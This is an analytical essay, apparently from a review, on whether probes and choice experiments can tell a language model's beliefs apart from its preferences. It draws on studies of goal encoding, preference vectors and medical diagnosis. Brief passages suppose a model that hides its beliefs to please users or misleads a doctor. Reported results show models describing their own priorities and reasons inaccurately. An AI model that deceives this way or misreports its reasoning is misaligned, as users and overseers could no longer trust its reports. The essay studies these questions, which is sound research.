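Friedman and Duede doubt that probes detect belief at all. Their main alternative is that probes detect acceptance, a notion from the philosopher Michael Bratman. People accept a claim when they treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not they believe it. The doctor who prescribed the drug despite thinking an infection unlikely accepted, for the purposes of treatment, that the patient had one. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, but what someone accepts varies with what is at stake.

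An accepted proposition affects what a model outputs, can turn up in any subject, and has to be roughly consistent with other accepted propositions. A representation of what the model accepts could therefore meet the four conditions just as well as a representation of what it believes could. Friedman and Duede think that designing data to distinguish the two kinds of representation is a research task in itself. They want researchers to begin with a system's behaviour across many realistic settings and combine this with evidence from inside the system.

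The objection is another form of holism, because what the doctor accepts depends on how much she minds missing an infection. It counts heavily against a probe tested only at fixed stakes, but less if researchers vary the stakes and watch how the probe responds. Suppose they tell a medical model that the drug has worse side effects than expected, but give it no new evidence about the patient. If the probe's score for "the patient has an infection" falls, the probe was measuring something closer to acceptance. If only the recommendation changes, that favours the view that the probe was measuring belief.

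A model also has to keep what it takes to be true apart from what it attributes to others. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a model reads that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red, and answers correctly about both. The researchers found that the model stores the colour in the same form either way, and that a separate mechanism selects whether to answer about Anna's belief or the real cup. According to Steele's summary of the work, which covers three models, using the activity that carries Anna's colour to alter the answer about reality, or the reverse, moved the answer 87 to 95 per cent of the way. A probe that detected only "blue" would therefore not reveal whether the model was representing the cup or Anna's opinion of it. These results concern a character's beliefs, not the model's own beliefs or goals, but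 they show that a model can store a content separately from whether it is someone's belief or a fact.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic about finding representations inside language models. They take five conditions from theories of representation: that internal states carry information about the world, cause the system's outputs, take part in familiar kinds of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. They argue that language models satisfy all five, with training as the process of selection. They reach no verdict on whether models have beliefs and desires, because they think the evidence about how models are disposed to act is not decisive. If interpretationists are right that a system must have both beliefs and desires or neither, this evidence matters for belief too, since a system whose behaviour is too disorganised for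 it to have desires would also lack beliefs.

The best evidence of organised behaviour comes from coding agents, which break a large task into parts, write and test the code, and try again if a plan fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that users set an agent's goals, that an agent usually starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and that a model's answers can change when someone rewords the question. One could reply that each session produces a different agent, or that the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal of pleasing the user, and so says things it doesn't believe. The same contradictory answers could therefore come from a model with no stable beliefs or from one with stable beliefs and a motive to hide them.

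They expect this question to be easier for philosophers who, like Fodor, think of beliefs as inner states, since researchers can see every inner state of a model. But researchers still have to find out which states act as beliefs and which as desires.

### Looking for goals

Several recent studies have tried to find goals inside a model. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) define a goal as a state that the model forms before acting, can achieve by different means, and maintains until the action is finished. They used simple coding tasks that each required a single check, such as whether a word is a palindrome, to find 122 attention heads whose combined output carried information about the next operation. They then tested the heads on 253 specifications, each listing two to four sub-tasks, by feeding the heads' output to a second run of the model that had no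 other information about the task. The second run described the next sub-task correctly about 60 per cent of the time when the output came from the end of the previous line of code, and over 90 per cent of the time when it came from three tokens before the operation began.

The experimenters also transplanted the output from a program in Python into one in C++, which made the model carry out the same operation in the C++ program in up to 96 per cent of cases. The model still did the task when they blocked access to the description of the sub-task for about 93 per cent of the heads in the upper layers, leaving only these 122 with access. But the 122 were not indispensable, since blocking access for them alone reduced performance only slightly. Performance dropped sharply only when the experimenters blocked access for a wider set of 250.

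The experimenters had the independent information that Chalmers asked for, because they wrote the specification. But to use it, they had to assume that the model does what it is told, which is an assumption about its goals, though a safe one in this setting. It is less clear whether they found a goal or a belief. They explain that the model has no way to carry a goal forward over many tokens, so it keeps rereading the specification and comparing it with the code written so far. The heads might therefore hold the belief that a palindrome check comes next, while a standing disposition to follow instructions supplies the desire. Transplanting that belief into another program would produce a palindrome check, just as transplanting a goal would.

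*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that has to find its way to a goal on a grid. Probes recovered the agent's position, the location of the goal and several planned moves. This is close to a thought log for one small world. But an agent can know where the goal is without wanting to reach it, and we know that this agent wants to reach it because the researchers gave it that task.

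Trade-offs are closer to what decision theorists mean by desire. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) looked for these. The researchers repeatedly offered a model two tasks, let it choose which to do, and calculated a utility for each task from the choices. They then trained a probe to predict the utilities from the model's activity. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

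The researchers call the vector of this probe's weights a preference vector. By adding it to the activity for one task and subtracting it from the activity for the other, they could move Gemma's chance of choosing the first task from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. The probe's scores also depended on the model's role. Harmless tasks scored higher than harmful ones when Gemma was in its normal role as an assistant, but the order reversed when a prompt told it to play an evil character. The steering methods they tried did not have a comparable effect on Qwen.

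The labels for this probe came from choices, so they may reflect beliefs as well as values. A model might choose a mathematics problem over a poem because it values mathematics more or because it expects to do mathematics better, and either would raise the problem's calculated utility. Preston and Baratta had the reverse difficulty when they inferred credences from prices, which may also reflect values.

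The preference vector also distinguishes true statements from false ones, although nobody trained it to. Gilg and colleagues used it to score 500 of each, and the averages were 1.9 standard deviations apart for Gemma and 1.27 for Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between the averages would classify about 83 and 74 per cent of the statements correctly. Gemma's preference probe would then do about as well as the early truth probes did before anyone added negations. This may be because a helpful assistant prefers to say true things, or because the model uses some of the same activity for "good" and for "true". Gilg and colleagues cite work that points towards the second explanation. Lu and colleagues found that a single axis in another Qwen model controls judgements about value, sentiment and truth.

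### A test of separation

Suppose that an AI system advises on whether to give the feverish patient the drug. If p is its credence in infection and B/H is the doctor's cost ratio, it should recommend treatment when

p/(1 − p) × B/H > 1

Tripling the odds of infection has the same effect on this product as tripling the cost ratio. If researchers steer the system and it starts to recommend the drug, they can't tell from that whether they changed the odds or the cost ratio. They need tasks that depend on only one of the two.

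| | Before steering | Odds of infection tripled | Cost ratio tripled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated chance that this patient has an infection | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Needless treatments it counts as equal to one missed infection | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Odds × cost ratio for this patient | 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Recommends treating this patient | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends treating someone with a stated 15% chance of infection | No | No | Yes |

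The researchers could fill in the second row by asking the system to choose between policies with known results, such as one that misses a single infection and one that treats five people needlessly. Those choices don't involve chances. For the last row, the researchers state a chance, as Mosteller and Nogee did, so they have to assume that the system believes what it is told.

An intervention on belief should change the system's estimate wherever infection matters, including its forecasts of laboratory results and its advice about isolating the patient, but not how it weighs side effects against money, delay or missed infections. An intervention on desire should change how it weighs these outcomes but not its estimate. A belief should also affect honest and dishonest systems differently. If researchers raise a system's credence that the patient has an infection, an honest system should become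 more willing to report one, while a system that is trying to mislead the doctor has more reason to deny it. Steering that merely made the word "infection" more likely would push both systems' answers in the same direction.

Nobody seems to have published a result in which one intervention shifts a system's estimates across tasks but not its trade-offs, and another shifts its trade-offs but not its estimates. Mendozza and Søgaard steer along directions that track truth, and Gilg and colleagues steer along one that tracks preference. But the preference vector also sorts true statements from false ones, so it is not an obvious candidate for the second intervention. A direction that tracks preference without tracking truth may still exist, since Gilg and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the only preference direction, and they found several independent ones that track preferences on tasks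 like those used in training.

The closest published comparison, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), offered models a choice between a sure gain and a lottery, and fitted curves for how the models weight probabilities and how they value gains. Inducing "fear" through the prompt changed both curves, so that the models gave high probabilities low weights and extra gains counted for less. This doesn't show that credences and utilities are inseparable inside a model, because fear might well change both curves in a person too, and a decision weight is not a credence.

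Some philosophers doubt that even a successful test would give a unique answer. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, objects that several incompatible sets of attitudes may satisfy every constraint equally well, in which case a thought log would depend partly on the interpreter's choices. The test would rule out many of these sets, because an interpretation that explained the system's new recommendation by a change of desire would be wrong about the second and last rows of the table. It would not rule out a reversed interpretation, like the one on which Felix wants to lose. We call Gilg and colleagues' direction a preference because adding it to a task makes the model choose that task. Someone who called it an aversion, and said that the model always picks whatever it is most averse to, would predict the same result from every intervention. To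 reject that description, we have to assume that the system tends to choose what it wants, which we cannot establish by measuring its activity.

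## What can an AI system's choices show about its beliefs and preferences?

Outside researchers can't train probes on most of the leading AI systems, because their developers keep the internals private. They can still ask a system questions and record what it chooses, much as Mosteller and Nogee did with their undergraduates. In some ways a language model is an easier subject than an undergraduate, because it doesn't get tired and doesn't remember its earlier answers unless it is shown them. But to work out its preferences from its choices, an experimenter still needs to know what it believes, and it isn't obvious how to ask.

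### Three ways to ask for a credence

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine the three usual methods of measuring a model's credence. To measure its credence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, we can ask how confident it is, ask it a hundred times whether he did and count the answers, or look up the probability it gives to "Yes" as the next token.

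A single report is unreliable because the model samples its text at random and could have given a different number. Counting answers over repeated samples avoids this problem, but the counts depend on temperature, a setting the user chooses to control how varied the output is. If a model answers "Yes" three times in four at a temperature of 1, the odds are 3 to 1. They become 9 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 1.7 to 1 at a temperature of 2, even though the model has learned nothing new. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature at which the developers trained the model, usually 1, but they see no positive reason to think that the counts would then match a credence.

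The probability that a language model answers "Yes" is also a poor measure of its confidence in a claim. "Sure" and "absolutely" affirm the claim too, so we should presumably add their probabilities. But "probably" expresses an attitude of its own, and nobody knows how to combine a 70 per cent chance of "Yes" with a 12 per cent chance of "probably". The figures also change if we ask "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" instead of "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?"

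Keeling and Street distinguish two views of credence. Mentalists take a credence to be a real state that helps to cause behaviour, while behaviourists take it to be only a number that, together with utilities, represents an agent's choices. They argue that AI researchers usually have the mentalist view in mind, because the evidence those researchers offer is reports and repeated answers, not consistent choices. Keeling and Street think it is plausible, but not settled, that language models have such states.

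### Could a rational agent hold the stated probability?

One way to check a reported credence is to see whether the model acts on it. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had a certain condition. In separate conversations, they gave the models the same descriptions and asked them to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They then tested whether any rational agent, whatever its preferences, could hold a model's stated probabilities and make the same choices.

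The patients came from two sets of real records, on structural heart disease and diabetes, and from two statistical models of feverish and crying children that a paediatric expert had built. The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on 200 patients per condition with five repetitions each. (None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, so newer ones may do better.)

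Their main test uses the true diagnosis, which the models never saw. Take a hundred patients to whom a model gives a probability of 0.3, and suppose that thirty of them are ill. If 0.3 is the credence behind the model's choices, it has no way to treat the thirty differently from the rest, and it should diagnose the condition about equally often in both groups. If it diagnoses twenty of the thirty and only fourteen of the other seventy, it has picked up something about these patients that the figure of 0.3 leaves out. In symbols, the action A must be independent of the true state θ given the stated probability p:

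A ⊥ θ | p

This holds for any penalties the model might assign to its mistakes. It also holds if the model makes random slips, or if it weights probabilities as people do in prospect theory, because the weight depends only on p.

All sixteen combinations of model and condition failed. To measure the extent of each failure, the researchers predicted the model's choices first from its stated probability alone, then from that probability and the true diagnosis together. Adding the diagnosis improved the predictions by between 0 and 23 per cent.

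A failure of this kind has several possible explanations. The model may think one patient is more likely to have the condition than another, although it reports 0.3 for both. Or it may think them equally likely to have it but consider a missed case worse in one of them, perhaps because she is a newborn. To allow for this, the researchers added the patient's description to their predictions. The true diagnosis then usually helped less, but it still made a statistically significant difference in twelve of the sixteen combinations, and Yamin and colleagues conclude that the context doesn't explain all of the inconsistency. That conclusion seems too strong, because everything a model knows about a patient is in the description, so adding the diagnosis could not improve a prediction that made full use of the description. The remaining difference more probably arises because their statistical method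 missed something in the descriptions. The first result still holds, but we can't tell from it whether the stated probability leaves out part of what the model believes or part of what it cares about. Noise in the reports could also produce that result, and repeated reports on the same patient did typically vary by about 0.1.

A further test looks for reversals. The difference in expected utility between diagnosing a condition and ruling it out is

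p × [U(diagnose, ill) − U(rule out, ill)] + (1 − p) × [U(diagnose, healthy) − U(rule out, healthy)]

This is a straight line in p, so as the stated probability rises, a rational agent's preference for one of the two should only strengthen or only weaken. The same applies to deferring, if adding a third option doesn't change the relative odds of the other two. The researchers counted as violations only the cases in which a higher probability went with fewer diagnoses, so they assumed that the models would rather diagnose sick people than healthy ones. The theory also allows the opposite preference, such as that of a doctor who wants to get every diagnosis wrong.

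Finally, the researchers checked whether the stated probability stays the same when the task changes, because a person's credence in rain shouldn't depend on what she stands to win by predicting it. They told the models that the answers would be scored by squared error or by absolute error, and in another version they told the models to use Bayesian reasoning.

| | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek R1 |
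| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better prediction from knowing the true diagnosis (range over four conditions) | 3 to 16% | 0 to 12% | 1 to 12% | −2 to 23% |
| Reversals between diagnosing and ruling out (worst condition) | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Reversals involving deferral (worst condition) | 30% | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Typical variation when they repeat the question | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
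| Typical change when they announce squared-error scoring | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Typical change when they ask for Bayesian reasoning | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

GPT-5 with high reasoning did best on the last two tests. Its answers also moved by only 0.06 when the researchers announced scoring by absolute error. Suppose a model interprets this as the distance between its answer and the truth, counting illness as 1 and health as 0. If its credence in illness is 0.3, an honest answer of 0.3 has an expected error of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, but an answer of 0 has an expected error of only 0.3. A model trying to minimize its expected error would therefore have moved its answers to 0 or 1. GPT-5 seems to have kept reporting a probability instead.

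Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that passing these tests proves little. A model that reported random numbers and made random diagnoses would pass the independence test perfectly. They also found that a model's probabilities could fit its choices without being consistent with one another. An overall estimate for a patient should equal the average of the estimates for each possible value of some further detail, weighted by how likely each value is. All the models' overall estimates were often far from this average.

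### Working out the costs

In May most of the same researchers went a step further. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, took the stated probability to be the model's belief and estimated its preferences from its choices. They used the same four models and four medical problems. If a false alarm costs F, a missed case costs M and deferring costs D, the expected costs for a patient are

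- diagnosing the condition: (1 − p) × F
- ruling it out: p × M
- deferring: D

They assumed that each model is noisily rational and looked for the costs that best explained its choices. As with the driver who prefers the motorway, only the ratios M/F and D/F are meaningful. They also asked each model which costs it would use, both in general and for particular patients.

The models described their own priorities poorly. All of them reported giving missed cases more weight, relative to false alarms, than their choices implied. The next table gives the percentage of patients for whom a model's choice was the best one under each set of weights.

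| Source of the costs | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's general report | 24 | 58 | 55 | 41 |
| The model's report about the particular patient | 28 | 58 | 60 | 32 |
| Its ordinary choices | 82 | 75 | 61 | 73 |
| Its choices when the prompt includes its own stated probability | 87 | 100 | 85 | 95 |
| Its choices when the prompt includes the true probability | 90 | 99 | 91 | 99 |
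| Its choices when the prompt says which costs to use | 77 | 77 | 77 | 74 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the reports, because the researchers fitted the other costs to the same choices those costs were then tested against. Still, two ratios can't fit every pattern of choices, and a gap between 24 and 82 per cent is large. The good match is less reassuring where models deferred almost every time, because a near-zero cost of deferring can explain those choices without showing much else.

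Telling a model which costs to use only partly worked. The costs implied by its choices usually moved towards the target, but DeepSeek R1's were the most likely to move the wrong way, and Llama's were the most likely to go too far. GPT-5's most often stopped short with minimal reasoning and were the most likely to come close with high reasoning.

### If the working credence is different

This second study relies entirely on the stated probability. As with the doctor's treatment threshold, M/F is (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability at which a model switches from ruling out the condition to diagnosing it. If the model diagnoses the condition from a reported 0.2 upward, it seems to treat a missed case as 4 times as bad as a false alarm. But if the credence that guides its decision is 0.4 whenever it reports 0.2, the ratio is only 1.5.

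The same applies to the finding that models exaggerate how much worse one error is than another. Suppose this model reports that a missed case is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. An analyst who trusts its reported probabilities will conclude that it has overstated the ratio. But if it acts on a credence of about 0.09 when it reports 0.2, the ratio of 10 is accurate and the model has overstated the chance of illness instead. Both explanations fit the same choices, but they call for different remedies, as with the two doctors.

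Yamin and colleagues checked how much errors in the stated probabilities would matter. When they added random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10 per cent on average, the median change in the cost ratios for ordinary choices was at most 2.5 per cent. Averaging five reports for each patient changed the ratios by less than 2 per cent. These checks deal with random errors, which largely cancel out over 200 patients. They would not detect a systematic error, such as a model always reporting half the credence it acts on.

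Showing the models their own stated probabilities changed their choices substantially. They deferred less, and the implied cost of deferring went up. This is some evidence of a systematic error, because if a model already had a credence of 0.1 that a patient was ill, telling it that the probability was 0.1 should have made no difference. Showing the models the true probabilities had a similar effect.

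The researchers also tried to predict how much each prompt would reduce the cost of a model's mistakes. They assumed that prompts stating the costs would change only the costs implied by the model's choices, and these predictions correlated with the results at 0.56. They assumed that prompts stating the true probability would change only the model's beliefs, and here the correlation was −0.26. The second correlation rose to 0.75 when they let the implied costs change as well, though some improvement was to be expected because they took the new costs from the choices they were trying to predict. They conclude that supplying a probability changes a model's effective preferences as well as its beliefs.

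Another explanation is that the prompt gives the model a credence that it had reported but had not been using. Suppose that false alarms and missed cases each carry a loss of 1 for a model, and deferring carries a loss of 0.25. When asked, the model reports a probability of 0.1 that a patient has a condition. In the separate conversation about the diagnosis, it never works out a probability and acts as if the chances were even. Diagnosing and ruling out then each have an expected loss of 0.5, so it defers. Once the prompt gives the probability as 0.1, ruling out has an expected loss of only 0.1, so the model rules the condition out. An analyst who assumes a credence of 0.1 throughout has to conclude that the loss from deferring was less than 0.1 at first and more than 0.1 later, even though the losses never changed.

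Both explanations fit the figures. The second also explains why even a model's own number makes a difference, but not why the stated probabilities respond to costs. When the researchers mentioned the costs before asking for a probability, Llama's answers typically moved by 0.22, compared with 0.10 when they merely repeated the question. GPT-5 with high reasoning moved by 0.11, hardly more than its usual 0.09.

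### Estimating beliefs from choices as well

An analyst who distrusts the stated probabilities could estimate beliefs and utilities together from the choices alone. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, examines what this would achieve. He too assumes that agents are noisily rational, and he sets the utility of the best consequence at 1 and that of the worst at 0. An agent's choices then depend on its beliefs, its utilities, and what he calls its sensitivity, which is how reliably it picks the option with the higher expected utility.

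In one of Helzner's tasks, a model chooses which insurance claim to send to two investigators, who each judge whether it deserves a closer look. The best result, with a utility of 1, is that both agree it does, and the worst, with a utility of 0, is that neither does. Suppose the model's choices show that a certain claim has an expected utility of 0.5. The model might give a probability of 0.6 to exactly one investigator agreeing and 0.2 to both, and a utility of 0.5 to exactly one agreeing, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5. Or the probabilities might be 0.4 and 0.4 and the utility 0.25, which gives the same total. Choices involving other claims narrow the possibilities, but in Helzner's simulations a change in the estimated beliefs could still be offset by a change in the estimated utilities at any realistic number of choices. The model's sensitivity to differences in expected utility was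 much easier to estimate.

In theory, one can find the utilities from unlimited data by adding choices with known odds, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. But when Helzner replaced 25 of 50 simulated choices with choices of this kind, the range of uncertainty about the utilities shrank by less than 1 per cent. By contrast, increasing the number of ordinary choices from 25 to 50 cut the error in estimates of sensitivity by 27 per cent.

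He then collected about 300 choices at each of five temperatures from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on insurance claims and on bets about the contents of urns. He found a clear relation between temperature and sensitivity in two of the four combinations of model and task. The beliefs could not be recovered here even in theory, because describing them took 64 numbers for the insurance task and 96 for the urns, while the thirty claims or bets gave only 29 independent comparisons.

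An analyst can thus learn how consistently a model pursues something while knowing little about what it thinks or wants. Even this requires assuming that the model is noisily rational. Without some assumption about how an agent chooses, any goal is compatible with any behaviour, as with Felix's chess.

### Preferences between descriptions

Some researchers ask models to compare outcomes directly, which avoids the need to estimate probabilities. According to Yamin and colleagues, Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025) does this with outcomes ranging from "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" to "You receive a horse".

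The model is choosing between two sentences rather than the outcomes they describe, as Davidson said of the subjects in betting experiments, so what we learn about its values depends on how it understands the sentences. For example, a language model can't keep a horse, so an option in which "you" receive one can be understood in different ways. If the model takes "you" to mean the person it is talking to, its answer may show how useful it thinks a horse would be to that person, but if it imagines itself as a character with a stable, its answer shows something else.

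Beliefs also affect how a model ranks outcomes, because desirability, in Jeffrey's sense, is a probability-weighted average over the ways a sentence could be true. The poverty rate might fall because people earn more or because officials have changed the definition. Suppose two models both value the first at 10, the second at 0 and a horse at 5. If one gives the first explanation a probability of 0.9, news of the fall is worth 9 to it, and it ranks the news above the horse. If the other gives that explanation a probability of 0.3, the news is worth 3 to it, and it ranks the horse higher. The models differ only in how far they trust official statistics, but someone who took the second model's ranking at face value would conclude that it cares more about horses than about the poor.

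More detailed descriptions, such as one stating that incomes have risen, would reduce this problem by leaving less room for suspicion. But no description can specify everything a model might care about, and a longer one gives the model more to misread.

### The reasons that models give

Researchers can also ask a model why it chose as it did. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared the reasons models gave with the reasons that best explained their choices. In some problems, a model was given two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. It had to pick the drug that would do more for a patient over five years and name the attribute that mattered most. Other problems concerned public policies and software.

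The researchers used 400 problems of each type to estimate how much weight a model gave to each attribute. Suppose one step up in efficacy adds 1.5 to a drug's score, and one step up in adherence adds 0.6. If the model chooses a drug that is one step better on both, efficacy influenced the choice most. If the model's explanation gives adherence as the main reason, that explanation is wrong, at least by this measure.

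Across four families of models, the weights correctly predicted 80.4 per cent of choices on new problems, but the models named the attribute the weights identified in only 61.0 per cent of cases. Some of the mismatches were near-ties. The stated reason differed from the estimated one 42 per cent of the time when the two largest contributions were close, and 11 per cent of the time when they were far apart. The models also weren't naming attributes at random. When the researchers replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border, hardly any model ever gave the replacement as its reason.

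To find out which reason actually affected the choice, they took 314 cases in which the two reasons differed and removed one attribute from the descriptions. Removing the attribute picked out by the estimated weights changed the choice in 59.2 per cent of cases, while removing the one the model named changed it in 36.0 per cent. So the estimated reasons have more influence than the stated ones, though the stated ones also have considerable influence.

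Freedman and Toni cautiously call these weights a kind of "superficial belief", following Eric Schwitzgebel's view that having a belief depends on stable patterns in what one says and does. But a heavy weight on safety could reflect a belief or a desire. The model may think that safer drugs do more for patients over five years, or it may favour safe drugs regardless of how much they help. The first reading seems more natural because the prompt sets the goal. One could test this reading by changing the goal to relief within a day. Durability should then count for much less if its weight reflects a belief about what helps, but it should still count if the model simply favours durable treatments. This test would work like the commuter's two environments and would fail in the same way if the model hadn't taken in the new goal.

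### Interpreting a model that plays many parts

Interpretationists can judge what a model believes and wants from its behaviour, so they don't need access to its internals. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies interpretationism to language agents, which combine a language model with files that store observations, goals and plans. In a simulated town that Park and colleagues built, one such agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every other resident, asked what they would like to do and changed its plans to suit them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that we could find very little connecting these conversations without mentioning the party, so interpretationists should attribute beliefs and desires to the agent. They reach the same conclusion on the view that beliefs and desires are dispositions to behave, which defines the two together,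 as Lewis did.

Reading the files of an agent like this doesn't by itself solve the problem of telling its beliefs from its desires, even though its memory records what it has seen and its desires are listed in a line beginning "You desire that". A sentence in a file is a desire only if it makes the agent act accordingly. If the file contained a sentence that the agent wanted the party to fail, and the agent went on inviting people and taking their suggestions, we would trust the behaviour over the file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept this. They count the sentences as beliefs and desires because of the dispositions that go with them.

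The files also make it unclear who has the desire. One language model produced the words of everyone in the town, and with a different backstory it would have tried to stop the party. The desire therefore seems to belong to the model and its files together. The same difficulty arises less neatly with ordinary chatbots, because instructions in a prompt can serve as a backstory, as the evil character did in Gilg and colleagues' experiment. In the February study by Yamin and colleagues, a request for Bayesian reasoning changed most models' probabilities more than a new scoring rule did, and the researchers compare it to a change of "persona".

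An interpretationist might say that the system is a single agent that wants to do what the prompt asks and plays whatever part that requires. The preferences that researchers infer from its diagnoses would then belong to the doctor it is playing. Similarly, we can't tell whether a playwright is cruel just from the lines they write for a cruel doctor. Alternatively, each prompt may produce a different agent, as each session of a coding agent might.

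The choice between these views affects what the medical experiments show. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the diagnosis in separate conversations so that one answer would not influence the other. If each conversation is a separate agent, they were comparing what one agent believed with what another did, and a mismatch doesn't show that either was irrational. Using a single conversation avoids this problem but lets the first answer influence the second. When the prompt included the probability GPT-5 had stated, the model, with high reasoning, made choices that fitted a single set of utilities for every patient, but it may have taken its credence from the prompt. Asking for the probability after the diagnosis would be no safer, since the model could pick a number that justified its diagnosis.
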